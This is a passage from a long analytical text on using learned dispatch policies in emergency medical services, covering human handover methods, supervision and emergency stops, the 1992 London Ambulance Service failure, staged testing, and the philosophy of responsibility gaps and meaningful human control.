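Software can also learn which cases a person should handle. Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, describe a method that chooses, at each step, whether the person or the machine acts. It tries to minimize the sum, over all steps, of

cost of the outcome + cost of who is in control + cost of a handover

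Suppose the expected outcome carries a penalty of 40 if the program handles a patient and 20 if the commander does. Using her attention adds 3 and the handover adds 4, for a total of 27, so the system hands her the case. If the program's expected penalty were 25, it would keep the case, although she would handle the patient better.

The system doesn't know at first how well each decision-maker performs. It makes the most optimistic assumption its data allow, which leads it to try the one it knows less about. The total loss in performance from this learning grows more slowly than the number of steps. That is acceptable in the simulated driving task that Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues used, but at a real crash it would mean giving a patient to the less proven decision-maker partly to see what happens. The learning should therefore take place in exercises, where designers control how often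 bridges are closed and bed counts are false.

Their main analysis also assumes that switching control doesn't change how anyone acts. A commander who receives patient 15 after the program has placed 14 others first has to find out which theatres are taken. If this makes her slower or her decisions worse, the system will have overestimated her performance.

A policy trained to act alone may also work poorly with a human commander. It can lead to situations that it would handle well but in which the commander will be in charge, much like the half-followed plan with the single theatre. *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage* (2021) addresses this by training the policy from the start on the assumption that a person will act in some states.

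### Delegating to a program with the medic's priorities

A person can also decide beforehand whether to trust a program and then leave the decisions to it. In October 2025, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) and DARPA, the US military research agency, tested whether people delegate more readily to an AI that shares their priorities. They held the trials at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire, using methods from DARPA's In the Moment programme.

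Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* (2026) describes a trial in which participants first worked through simulated mass-casualty scenarios on a computer and then in virtual reality. The scenarios revealed their priorities where there was no correct answer, such as whether they would treat an injured attacker or the victim first, how much they cared about the number of lives saved or the quality of those lives, and whether they would favour someone from a similar military background. An AI then played a lead medic whose priorities either matched theirs or didn't. Participants reviewed the medic's decisions and said whether they would delegate to that medic. They learned only afterwards that it was an AI.

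Dstl's March 2026 account gives no results, and Langford reported in the *UK Defence Journal* that the analysis was still under way. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), a journal article, reports the link its title describes. Even a strong result would show only that people are willing to delegate, not that delegating improves outcomes for casualties. Because participants didn't know the medic was an AI, the result might not apply to people who do know.

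Measuring someone's priorities takes some effort. In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, a paper from the same DARPA programme, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) represent each priority as a distribution, because the same medic may lean towards saving the most lives in one case and towards helping the worst injured in another. They then measure how far the AI's distribution differs from the medic's. Their early analysis suggested that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 test questions per person for each scenario, but they used fewer and smoothed the results statistically.

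Matching a program closely to one person's priorities can be a fault. *ALIGN* (2025) describes a language-model program that chooses which of two injured people to treat first, a thief or the less seriously injured person who tried to stop him. Without adjustment, it chooses the thief because his injuries are worse. When its developers set it to value "moral desert" highly, it chooses the other person because he has more "moral merit". A particular medic might do the same, but an ambulance service could hardly adopt it as a policy. Kitware (2025), a software company that worked with data from the DARPA programme, also says that earlier language-model methods matched people's priorities only coarsely and were affected by the models' own biases.

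For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, matching would mean training several versions with different reward weights and choosing one before an incident. A commander who thinks that all deaths should count equally could then use a policy that agrees with her. The service would still have to decide which versions to offer, or a patient's chances would depend on who was on duty. (They partly do already.)

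### Supervising the policy as a whole

A service can also leave individual choices to the policy and control the conditions under which it acts. The simplest way is to set limits in advance. The Toronto program already had one, since it couldn't exceed a hospital's recorded capacity. Other limits might forbid sending a burned patient to a hospital without a burns unit, or leaving the north of the city without an ambulance. Programmers call this action masking, and it restricts the machine in the way that a shortlist restricts the person. It takes almost no time, but it depends on accurate data. If a burned patient's record doesn't mention burns, the policy could still send them to a hospital without a burns unit. The service also has to decide what happens when every option breaks a limit, and it seems sensible to call the commander in that case.

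A service could also allow autonomy only for some types of incident. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that whether to delegate depends on how well the agent's values match ours, how accurate its beliefs are, and which actions it has available. Trusting an agent with every kind of problem requires an almost perfect match of values and complete trust in its beliefs. Handing over control should be easier to justify for a narrower task, especially if the possible harm is small. For example, a service might let the policy reposition idle ambulances on an ordinary day but require human approval for choosing hospitals after a crash.

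Dividing control by type of incident depends on recognizing the type early. A call about "a car accident" may turn out to involve a coach with 40 passengers after the policy has sent three ambulances to the wrong place. The rules should therefore define the events that end the policy's authority, such as a tenth casualty or a hospital that stops reporting its beds, as well as those that start it.

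A timed veto keeps a person closer to the individual decisions, but it works badly when several arrive at once. If six ambulances are ready together and each proposal has a 20-second clock, a commander who needs a minute per case will still be reviewing the first when all six crews have left. Running the clocks one after another would delay the last crew by two minutes and still give her only 20 seconds per case. It is better to keep the veto open while the crew is busy anyway. If loading a patient takes four minutes, this delays nobody and lets her review four of the six cases properly. The cases where a mistake would do the most harm need to reach her first.

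An emergency stop takes the policy out of action entirely. It only helps if the service has a plan for what follows, since ambulances will be on the road and patients waiting. Crews with a patient on board could continue to their destination, while the rest follow a simple rule, such as choosing the nearest hospital with everything the patient needs. The commander may be badly prepared to take over herself. Fischer and colleagues note from earlier research that people who supervise automation can lose track of the situation and, over time, lose the skill to do the task by hand. A service that relies on a stop button should therefore practise using it and managing the hour that follows.

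### What services use

The dispatch trials in Copenhagen and Sweden are at the cautious end of this range. The Copenhagen alerts helped with call handling. The Swedish risk score was closer to allocation, but a dispatcher still chose who got the ambulance. The agencies that spoke to Pettet and colleagues follow the nearest-unit rule.

The evidence for learned allocation, by contrast, comes from simulations, such as those of Toronto and Nashville. Fire services have even less direct evidence, since the wildfire study used a game. The military work is also experimental. In addition to the delegation trials, it includes a contest described by DARPA (2025), in which drones and ground robots assessed casualties in a staged plane crash and a night ambush. Medics worked alongside the technology teams for the first time. The machines helped identify injuries but did not decide where anyone should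 go.

None of these studies describes an ambulance or fire service that lets a learned policy dispatch vehicles or choose hospitals without a person's approval. This is weak evidence that no service does so in 2026, because a service can buy and use such software without publishing anything about it.

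## Finding out when the policy is wrong

On 26 October 1992, the London Ambulance Service, then the largest in the world, handed most of its dispatching to a program that chose which ambulance went to which call. By the following afternoon, it had returned to partly manual working. The service failed mainly because the data was wrong and staff could no longer step in, and a learned policy would be vulnerable to both problems. The program followed written rules rather than learning, so the case doesn't show how well a learned policy chooses.

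### London, October and November 1992

South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes a computer program that replaced a paper system for dispatching ambulances. Under the old system, a control assistant wrote each call on a form, a conveyor belt carried the form across the control room, and an allocator picked an ambulance using notes on each vehicle. The new program took each vehicle's position from a tracking system and its status from buttons that the crew pressed in the cab. For each call, it proposed the nearest vehicle that it recorded as free. If that vehicle could arrive within 11 minutes, the person who had answered the phone could accept the proposal and send the vehicle. Otherwise, the call went to a human allocator.

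This design needed almost perfect information, and months of partial use had shown that the information was often wrong. Radio messages failed in black spots and at shift changes, when many crews logged on at once. Some crews took a different vehicle from the one they had logged on to. A faulty formula caused the program to miss every 53rd vehicle in the fleet. Staff could correct many of these errors because they had printed copies of the calls and because each of London's three divisions had an allocator working with a radio operator and a dispatcher.

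On 26 October, managers rearranged the control room, removed the paper backup, separated the allocators from the radio operators and combined the three divisions into one, all at once. They also told staff to use only the program's proposals and to keep voice contact with crews to a minimum.

Early that morning there were few calls, and staff could cope. As calls increased, so did the number of wrong positions and statuses. If a crew finishes a job in a black spot and its message doesn't get through, the program still counts the ambulance as busy and sends one from farther away, which leaves a gap somewhere else. In London, the program sometimes sent several vehicles to the same incident. It also put calls that a crew had already dealt with back on the waiting list if the crew's button presses arrived out of order. With fewer ambulances apparently free, it had to search a wider area, so each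 proposal took longer.

Inconsistent data also produced exception messages, which a person had to sort out. Unanswered messages generated more messages, the growing queue slowed the system down, and older messages scrolled off the top of the screen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff clear 10 messages a minute, that 8 new ones arrive, and that each unanswered message produces another every 20 minutes on average. If N messages are waiting, the queue changes each minute by

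8 + N/20 − 10 = N/20 − 2

When fewer than 40 messages are waiting, the queue shrinks and staff seem to be coping, but above that it grows faster and faster even though they are working just as hard. One burst of calls can be enough to push it past 40. In London, someone cleared the queue to speed up the system, which probably left more calls without an ambulance.

Patients who were still waiting rang again, and the average time to answer a call rose to about ten minutes. Frustrated crews may have pressed their buttons in the wrong order or responded in a different vehicle, which made the data worse.

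On 28 October, the Health Secretary, Virginia Bottomley, told Parliament that "exceptional circumstances" had led to the breakdown (Hansard, 1992). The inquiry found that the service carried fewer patients on each of the two days than on an average day that month. The additional calls were largely duplicates that the system hadn't recognized and calls from people asking where their ambulance was. The computer hadn't failed in a technical sense on those days, and "overall the system did what it had been designed to do".

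The system did fail on 4 November. By then, staff were again choosing ambulances themselves, although they still took calls on the computer and printed them out. Shortly after 2 a.m., the system slowed down and then locked up because it had run out of memory. Three weeks earlier, a programmer at the supplier, Systems Options, had left in code that used up a little memory each time a vehicle was sent. A second server should have taken over, but the supplier had set up the switchover only for the paperless version, and nobody had tested it with printers in use. Staff listened to the voice recordings to make sure that no call was missing, then went back to paper. There was little disruption because few people were calling at that hour.

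The inquiry criticized almost everyone who had a say in the project, including South West Thames Regional Health Authority, which had commissioned it. The service's managers had insisted on an impossible timetable and ignored warnings about it. They put the system into full use with 81 reported problems unresolved, two of which the service itself classed as severe. The project team gave the service's board a misleading impression of the supplier's experience and didn't show it a reference that raised doubts. The board and the health authority repeatedly accepted assurances that all would be well, and neither commissioned a full independent review. The project was beyond Systems Options' abilities, though the inquiry thought that no software company could have delivered a working system in the time allowed.

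Managers had constantly blamed ambulance crews for deliberately misusing the system. The inquiry found no direct evidence of this and thought any misuse could only have been one of many causes. Bottomley now spoke of failures "on all sides" (Hansard, 1993), and the board's chairman, Jim Harris, resigned (The Independent).

It is unclear whether anyone died as a result. *Safety failure*, a later account, repeats a general belief that about 20 people did, but that figure needs better support. The inquiry stated that no coroner's court had concluded that a late ambulance caused a death. There may still have been such deaths, because it is often hard to tell whether a patient would have survived with faster help.

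### What to look for

London's main problem was bad data, but a learned policy can go wrong in at least four other ways. Each leaves signs a service can look for, and the service can test for each before using the policy.

| Failure | Visible sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions unlike training | Incidents outside the range of the training data; more overrides | Scenarios with closed bridges, silent hospitals or unfamiliar injuries |
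| Stale or missing data | Ambulances that aren't where the screen shows them; repeat calls | The same scenarios with delayed, deleted and false records |
| A reward that omits something | A good score alongside queues or complaints | Measures that the reward doesn't contain |
| Averages that hide poor service | Long waits in one district or at one time of day | Separate results for each district, hour and type of patient |
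| One error repeated for every patient | The same mistake on every shift and in every district | Pairs of records that differ in a single fact |

### Conditions unlike training

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a policy was trained and those in which it is used. It is hard to notice because a policy produces an answer for almost any input, and the answer looks the same whether or not the situation resembles those in training. Shuvo, Fime and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-enabled collaborative intelligence in search and rescue robotics*, conclude that reinforcement learning is most reliable in rescue work when real conditions resemble the training simulation, and that this is rarely guaranteed in a disaster.

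Researchers have used reinforcement learning on intensive care records to train policies that recommend treatments, such as fluids and drugs, for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Much of what such a policy depends on is different in an emergency department. *Harnessing artificial intelligence in sepsis care* points out that intensive care often has continuous monitoring, which suits these methods, and recommends simpler models for emergency departments.

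The timing may not suit emergency care either. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* describes a policy that makes one decision about steroid treatment every 24 hours, and warns that this can miss a rapid decline. Many emergency patients will have gone home or to a ward before such a policy makes a second decision.

The hospital would also have trouble finding out whether the policy worked in its new setting. According to *Development and Validation of Machine Learning Models to Identify Emergency Department Patients*, a study of kidney injury, most emergency patients go home, where nobody measures their outcomes. An ambulance service has a similar gap in its data if it learns about deaths in hospital but not about patients who got worse after being sent home.

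A simple safeguard compares each incident with the training data and alerts a person when any value is out of range. For the Toronto program, an incident with 600 casualties would trigger it, because the training incidents had at most 500. But this check misses unusual combinations. The training data may include incidents with twenty casualties, a closed bridge or a full burns unit, but none with all three.

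### Wrong and outdated data

The London inquiry accepted that location errors and communication failures are hard to simulate, but thought the project team could have built a suitable number of them into an automated test. It found no evidence that anyone had.

Testing a learned policy should establish how much bad data the policy can tolerate. The service can replay the same incidents with more of the vehicle positions wrong each time, and compare the policy with a simple nearest-unit rule that gets the same data. If, for example, the policy does better than the rule when 1% of positions are wrong but worse when 5% are, the service knows roughly when to stop using the policy.

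The system also needs to show when data is missing, so that an old count isn't mistaken for spare capacity. If a hospital's connection fails while it has three free operating theatres, the screen may go on showing three for hours. Each count should therefore carry the time of its last update, and the policy should treat an old count as uncertain. Training only on current counts doesn't teach the policy to do this.

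### A policy that matched a simple rule

The 2026 revision of *Rule-based and reinforcement-learning policies for resource allocation in a pediatric echo lab*, by Sun, Tierney and colleagues, shows how a reward can leave something out and how an average can hide the omission. The study simulated a children's hospital laboratory that does ultrasound scans of the heart, including those of unborn babies (fetal scans). The laboratory had seven rooms, six staff to do the scans and 38 appointments a day. The patients were routine outpatients, so the study doesn't cover emergencies.

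Sun and colleagues trained the policy on 30,000 simulated days, then compared it with simple rules on 365 new ones. One of the best rules served patients who had arrived on time first, then late arrivals, then early ones, and within each group it took whoever had waited longest. Patients waited about as long on average under the learned policy as under this rule, but the policy incurred more penalties after the laboratory closed at 5 p.m., when some patients were still waiting.

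The discount factor γ probably contributed to this. It was 0.99 per minute, so at noon a penalty due at 5 p.m., 300 steps later, counted for 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, of its full value. The penalty for each patient still waiting after closing was 10 points a minute, worth about half a point at noon, while the penalty for keeping a punctual patient waiting for one minute at noon was 4 points. Training therefore did little to make the policy account for the end of the day. Sun and colleagues list this among the policy's likely weaknesses.

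The reward also had no penalty for patients who had arrived early and were waiting before 5 p.m. At 8 a.m. in one simulation, the simple rule started scans for a punctual patient and an early one, while the learned policy started only the punctual patient's. Starting both would generally have been better, because using a room that early in the day affects later patients very little. The missing penalty is much easier to notice in a list of decisions than in a total score.

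Fetal patients waited longer than the others under every policy in the comparison. Reserving a room and a member of staff for them shortened their waits and lengthened everyone else's, but barely changed the overall average. A hospital that looked only at the average could not tell these arrangements apart. An ambulance service has the same problem with its districts, even if its reward includes a fairness term, because that term may compare the wrong groups.

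When resources were scarce, with four rooms and three staff, patients waited longer under the learned policy than under the best simple rules. Sun and colleagues also raised the share of patients who didn't turn up from 10% to as much as 40%, without retraining the policy, and it responded much as the simple rule did. Changing the conditions without retraining is a useful test, but this version was easy because missed appointments make the day less busy. They also ran harder versions, with longer scans and less punctual patients.

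Reinforcement learning might still do better in such a laboratory. The simulator was based on one week of records covering 184 patients, and Sun and colleagues didn't check its results against the real laboratory's. They also trained the policy only once, and a second run might have produced a better or worse one. But a hospital that saw these results would have little reason to replace the rule, which is easier to explain and did better after closing time.

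### The same mistake for every patient

A mistake in a policy can affect every patient it applies to. Suppose ten dispatchers each have a 10% chance of misunderstanding a new instruction about burned patients. On average, one of them gets it wrong, and about a tenth of burned patients go to the wrong hospital. If a single policy replaces the dispatchers and has a 10% chance of the same error, the expected number of mistakes is the same, but there is a 10% chance that every burned patient goes to the wrong hospital.

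The dispatchers' mistake is also easier to find because their colleagues do something different. With only one policy, there is nothing to compare it with, and a consistent mistake can look like normal practice. The London program made this kind of mistake when it left out every 53rd vehicle, and the fault remained until October 1992.

A service can test the policy by giving it two records that differ in a single fact. If adding "needs burns centre" to patients' records never changes where they are sent, the policy may not be using the entry. The service can also run a simple rule alongside the policy and compare their decisions. Differences scattered across many cases may just mean that the policy plans further ahead, but differences for almost every child suggest a fault in how it handles children.

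### Why taking over is hard

If any of these failures appears during an incident, someone may have to take over. Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people are often badly placed to do so. Skills fade without use, and operators who only watch a machine get little practice. Yet they have to step in when something unusual has happened, which takes more skill than the ordinary work. They also need an up-to-date picture of the situation, which people build up as they do a job by hand.

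A commander who takes over partway through the response to the train crash may catch up on the earlier assignments in a few minutes if she has chosen hospitals every week for years. If the policy has chosen them for the past two years, she will be slower, and the situation will probably be harder than the ones she remembers.

In London's first failure, on 26 October, staff had lost their paper records and their usual places and colleagues, and they couldn't correct the program's mistakes. By the second, on 4 November, they had been choosing ambulances by hand for a week, and they managed without the computer. The second failure happened on a quiet night, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that it's worth keeping staff in practice at choosing ambulances by hand and keeping a paper record of current calls.

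Training is a poor substitute for practice if it comes too early. Much of London's training took place well before the system's original launch date, and the inquiry's report describes significant "skills decay" by the time staff needed the training. Those skills were in using the new system, but there is no obvious reason why skill in choosing ambulances by hand would last longer without use.

### Testing in stages

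The London managers had planned to move from paper to full automation in a single step. When the software wasn't ready, they introduced it in parts and kept changing it, so they never had a stable version to test as a whole. The inquiry recommended proving each stage before starting the next. For a learned policy, the first stage should be tests that put no patient at risk.

The service should first test the policy on held-out scenarios, which were not used in training. Some should stay hidden from the developers until the final test. If developers adjust the policy after every failed test, they gradually fit it to the test scenarios, and the results become less useful for predicting how it will handle new incidents. The service should decide what counts as a pass before testing begins, and the tests should include far more simultaneous calls than it expects on a normal day.

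The service can then replay past incidents, giving the policy the information available at each moment, including updates that came late. This shows how the policy performs on real data and whether it makes proposals that no competent dispatcher would accept. But it can't show what would have happened if a dispatcher had made a different choice.

Statisticians try to get round this by giving each recorded decision a weight:

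weight = chance that the policy makes this choice / chance that the dispatcher made it

Suppose dispatchers sent 20 of 1,000 similar patients to the general hospital and the rest to the trauma centre, and the policy would send all of them to the general hospital. Each of the 20 patients has a weight of 1 / 0.02 = 50, and the other 980 have a weight of zero. The policy's estimated death rate therefore depends entirely on 20 patients, and one more death among them would raise it by five percentage points. A worse problem is that the dispatchers may have chosen those 20 because they looked better than their severity codes suggested. If so, the general hospital will look safer than it is, and more records of the same kind won't correct this.

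*How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) notes that policies for treating sepsis appear to reduce deaths when researchers test them on past records, while studies with clinicians suggest that the policies' advice is often spurious. In the paper's preliminary experiments, knowing what clinicians had done didn't significantly improve predictions of how a patient's illness would change. This may be because clinicians treated similar patients in much the same way, so the records contained few alternatives to learn from. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* adds that records leave out some influences on clinicians' decisions, such as their general impression of the patient. It calls for tests on new patients before such models guide treatment.

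Replay is also limited for ambulances. If the policy sends a different ambulance at 10:05, the recorded positions at 10:20 no longer apply, and only a simulator can estimate what would happen for the rest of the day.

Next, the policy can run silently beside human dispatchers, receiving live data and recording choices that the dispatchers on duty don't see. This tests the data connections and the policy's speed under a real workload. Experienced dispatchers can later review the cases where the policy disagreed with their colleagues, without knowing which choice was whose. But they can't know what would have happened if the policy's choice had been followed, and the test covers only situations that human decisions produced. Silent running also can't show how crews will react to the policy's instructions, and crews' reactions mattered a great deal in London.

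A limited trial is the first stage that affects patients. It could cover one district and one kind of decision, such as where idle ambulances wait. Switching between the new policy and the existing one by day is better than switching by call, because sending an ambulance to one patient changes which ambulances are available for the next.

A trial like this can find serious harm fairly quickly, but small benefits take much longer to confirm. Suppose the daily average response time has a standard deviation of 20 seconds. The service then needs about 16 days with the policy and 16 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-second difference at the usual 5% significance level. It needs about 250 days of each to detect a 5-second difference, which is what the trained programs saved in the five-region Nashville simulation. A month without signs of trouble therefore doesn't show that the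 policy is better than the old rule.

Before the policy goes into regular use, the service needs to set limits for the measures it will monitor. These could include how many vehicles haven't reported their position recently, how many exception messages are waiting, how often people ring again, and how long patients wait in the worst-served district. The event log that investigators would need after a bad outcome can supply most of these figures.

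Some errors don't show up in the log, because a crew's recorded position can be wrong even when its timestamp is recent. Staff could radio 20 randomly chosen crews an hour and ask where they are. If 5% of positions were wrong, the chance of finding no error would be 36% after one hour and about 5% after three. Random checks are therefore too slow to catch a sudden failure, but they can reveal a gradual one.

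Reaching a limit should have a fixed consequence, such as returning one district to human dispatch within five minutes. In London, a senior official of the health authority raised concerns about the system in writing and in meetings throughout 1992, and each time the authority accepted the chief executive's assurances. If reaching a limit only leads to another discussion, that discussion could easily end the same way. In the exception-message example, the limit would have to be well below 40, since at 40 the staff can no longer catch up.

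Finally, the service has to rehearse the return to manual working at a realistic workload. According to its *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017), London Ambulance Service had extensive contingency plans, including for computer failures, and was receiving 1.6 million calls a year. That is about 4,400 a day, compared with 2,000 to 2,500 in 1992, so a paper system that coped then might not cope now. In a useful rehearsal, the service would switch the policy off without warning during a simulated busy shift and measure how long staff take to locate every ambulance and waiting patient. Dispatchers could also choose ambulances by hand on some ordinary shifts, so that they have practised before a failure. If the policy is better than they are, those shifts will make the service slightly worse, and the service should count that as a disadvantage of using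 the policy.

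## Deciding who answers when the policy acts alone

Suppose that a policy acting alone sends a critical patient to the best-equipped hospital, 50 minutes away. Another hospital, 12 minutes away, has all but one of the resources he needs. In the simulator where the policy trained, patients like him survived for an hour without treatment, so the distant hospital scored slightly higher, by the arithmetic of the earlier two-hospital example. He dies on the road after 45 minutes, but would have lived at the nearer hospital. Nobody reviewed the choice, because the service had dropped review after tests in which the policy did better alone. His family could reasonably ask who answers for his death.

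### The argument that nobody is to blame

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Applied to this patient, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is to blame for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. Nobody knew that the policy would send this patient to the distant hospital, and nobody controlled that choice.
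3. So nobody is to blame for his death.

With an ordinary machine, somebody usually has the knowledge and control needed to be held responsible. Matthias points out that the operating manual describes how the machine will behave, so the operator answers for the results if it works as described, and the manufacturer answers if it doesn't. A learning machine has no such description. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the shortest possible average, but it could not have predicted this wait. For Matthias, a statistical guarantee doesn't settle who is responsible for a particular error.

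Part of Matthias's argument doesn't fit the patient's case, because he assumes that a reinforcement learning system keeps learning while in use. Such a system makes mistakes as it explores, and nobody can check it completely because it keeps changing. But an ambulance service can train a policy in a simulator and freeze it before the first real patient. Engineers can then enter the same patient a thousand times, varying the length of the drive, and see where the policy sends him. Matthias is still right that a neural network contains no list of rules to read. People can learn what it will do only by trying cases, and they can't try them all. The second premise is therefore weaker for a frozen policy than for the lift, but not plainly false.

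### Earlier choices

The policy selected this patient's hospital, but people made the decisions that led to that selection. A team wrote a reward that treats survival times as exact. The medical director decided which incidents the policy could handle, and the board approved its use and removed review. We blame a drunk driver who hits a pedestrian for having driven at all, even if she couldn't avoid him by the time she saw him. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) applies the same reasoning to a commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable weapon that then kills civilians. He is to blame even though he couldn't foresee those deaths, because he could foresee that he wouldn't be able to predict what the weapon would do.

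This is a good reply in the patient's case because the flaw was easy to find. Anyone who had worked through the reward by hand for a 50-minute drive would have noticed the missing safety margin. The reply would be weaker if the network had reacted to an unusual combination of entries that no reasonable test would include.

It also leaves open whether the board did anything wrong. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 critical patients die when a commander reviews the policy's choices, and 25 die when she doesn't. Dropping review might save 20 of the 30 but lead to the deaths of 15 others, including this patient. The board knew there would be such people, though not who they would be, and accepted this because fewer would die overall. If that decision was justified, the board can explain the death without deserving blame for it.

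Some philosophers find this acceptable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a 2016 proposal by Simpson and Müller, who compare AI with bridges. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and we don't insist on finding a culprit. Simpson and Müller require society to reduce both the total risk and the risk to each person as far as is technically feasible. The requirement about each person's risk matters to the 15, because a lower total doesn't justify exposing someone to a risk that could easily have been lower.

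People still disagree about what counts as reasonable care with AI, whereas engineers have long-established standards for bridges. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also worry about leaving the standard to experts, who may honestly believe they did all that could be expected even when a well-informed outsider would disagree. They note that courts have been moving away from relying only on doctors' opinions to decide what counts as medical negligence. For this patient, the dispute would be over whether the reward should have included a safety margin on survival times. An experienced paramedic would probably say at once that it should have, but a programmer might never have thought of it.

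### The organisation answers

Another reply is that the ambulance service can answer as an organisation. It can explain the death, apologise, change the reward function and pay compensation without needing a single employee who knew everything. Families already deal with hospitals and railways in this way.

Organisations had responsibility gaps long before they used AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe the "problem of many hands", in which a harm results from many small contributions and each contributor has a fair excuse. Here the team that wrote the reward relied on the simulator's survival times, the simulator's designers relied on old records, and the board relied on a test report. If only the service is held accountable, none of them has much reason to be more careful next time. The service may apologise sincerely, but the reward may still lack a safety margin a year later because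 nobody was responsible for adding one.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think people have treated several problems as one. Matthias's argument concerns what they call the culpability gap, in which nobody deserves blame. They add three other gaps, all of which could arise in this case.

A moral accountability gap opens when people can't explain to each other what they did and why. For example, an ambulance crew may pass the nearer hospital because the system routed them to another, and have no other reason to give the patient's widow. A public accountability gap opens when a public body can't explain itself to citizens. Families used to be able to question the dispatcher who made the decision. Now much of the discretion lies with programmers and data analysts, often at a private supplier reluctant to disclose how its product works. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite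 Virginia Eubanks's account of welfare systems in some US states, where contractors were unable or unwilling to explain the systems' mistakes.

The active responsibility gap arises before any harm occurs. People who build or use a system may not see preventing harm as their job, or may lack the skill or motivation to do it. For example, an engineer might think survival times are the doctors' responsibility, while the doctors think everything in the formula is the engineer's.

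These distinctions are useful because a service can close some gaps while another stays open. For example, it can explain a death for which nobody deserves blame. Better technical explanations of the network would help only partly. An analysis that takes specialists three weeks can explain the death, but it comes too late to help anyone prevent it. Such explanations aren't always necessary either, since a director who knowingly approved a policy she couldn't predict can answer for that approval. The distinctions don't settle whether a family that wants someone to blame should be content with an explanation.

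### Denying the gap, or welcoming it

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, thinks that technology has created no responsibility gap, so he disagrees both with those who would restrict or ban AI because of one and with those who want to bridge it. Kiener (2025) argues that harm caused by AI leaves many people responsible rather than none. This seems partly right in the patient's case, because the reward's designers, the medical director and the board all have something to answer for. But it doesn't settle how to divide responsibility among them, and without a clear division, a family sent from one office to the next may be no better off than if no one were responsible.

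In *Responsibility gaps and technology*, Oimann and Tollon connect the debate to an older one about how much reactions such as resentment matter to responsibility. If being responsible means being a fitting target of resentment, there may be nobody the widow can fittingly resent. If it means having to explain what happened and put it right, a person can nearly always take on that role. Some of the disagreement about whether a responsibility gap exists probably comes from using "responsible" in these two ways.

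*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. In triage, whoever decides which of two patients gets the last intensive care bed may feel guilty for years, although neither choice was wrong. Letting a policy decide could spare that person the guilt. But somebody still had to set the weights the policy uses, and so made the tragic choice earlier, in a calmer moment. No such dilemma excuses what happened to the patient on the road, because nobody else needed his place at the nearer hospital.

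### Meaningful human control

A service can also ask what kind of control would make it fair to hold people responsible. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics thought that requiring an operator somewhere in the process was not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave the phrase a philosophical definition with two conditions, tracking and tracing, neither of which requires a person to approve each action.

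Tracking means that the system, including the people and procedures around the software, responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. One test is to change a morally relevant fact and check whether the outcome changes. Suppose the medic at the scene sees that the patient is deteriorating unusually fast, which is a strong reason to choose the nearer hospital. The patient's record has no entry for this, so the policy sends him to the distant hospital however fast he is deteriorating. If the crew had the authority to change the destination, the system could respond to the medic's reason even though the policy can't. Without that authority, the system fails the tracking condition.

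*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* acknowledges that the tracking condition doesn't determine whose reasons count. A policy that reserves trauma places for patients with a better chance of survival responds to a service's aim of saving as many lives as possible, but not to a father's wish to have his dying daughter treated at the best hospital in the region. People who accept the same definition of tracking can still disagree about whether this policy satisfies it, because they disagree about what the service should aim to do.

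Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can and can't do and recognizes that others may rightly hold her to account for it. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, she also needs the capacity to fulfil that role. In the patient's case, the engineer knows that the reward has no safety margin but believes that the survival times are accurate. The medical director knows that they can easily be wrong by 15 minutes but has never seen the formula. The board knows neither fact. All the necessary knowledge existed inside the service, but no one person had all of it, so the tracing condition fails too. An afternoon in which the engineer and the medical director went through 20 worked cases together might have been enough to satisfy it.

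A policy that acts without supervision could meet both conditions in a simple enough setting. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a self-driving car in its own lane, with readable signs and few surprises, but they doubt that present machines could meet the conditions on a battlefield. An unsupervised policy is more likely to meet them when positioning idle ambulances, which is more like the driving example, than when choosing hospitals after a crash, which is more like the battlefield.

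Meaningful human control is a popular idea in medicine, but its meaning isn't settled. The review *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* found no consistent view of which conditions are essential. Of the works it analysed, 17 mentioned tracing and 12 mentioned tracking. A service that claims to have meaningful human control over its policy should therefore specify which conditions it means and how it has checked them.

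### The supervisor who takes the blame

In another version of the case, the service keeps a duty officer, who has 20 seconds to veto each of the policy's choices. Six ambulances are ready at the same time, and she is looking at another patient's record when this patient's 20 seconds run out. The log entry is "no objection". After the patient dies, the service tells his family that a trained officer was overseeing the policy.

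By Matthias's first premise, the officer isn't to blame. If she had looked, she would have seen a critical patient on his way to a hospital that had everything he needed. She couldn't have seen from the screen that he was getting worse, and she had no time to ask. By adding her, the service gave the family someone to blame but added no knowledge or control, so if there was a responsibility gap before, there still is.

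In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish compares people in this position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it by leaving the blame with whoever happened to be nearest.

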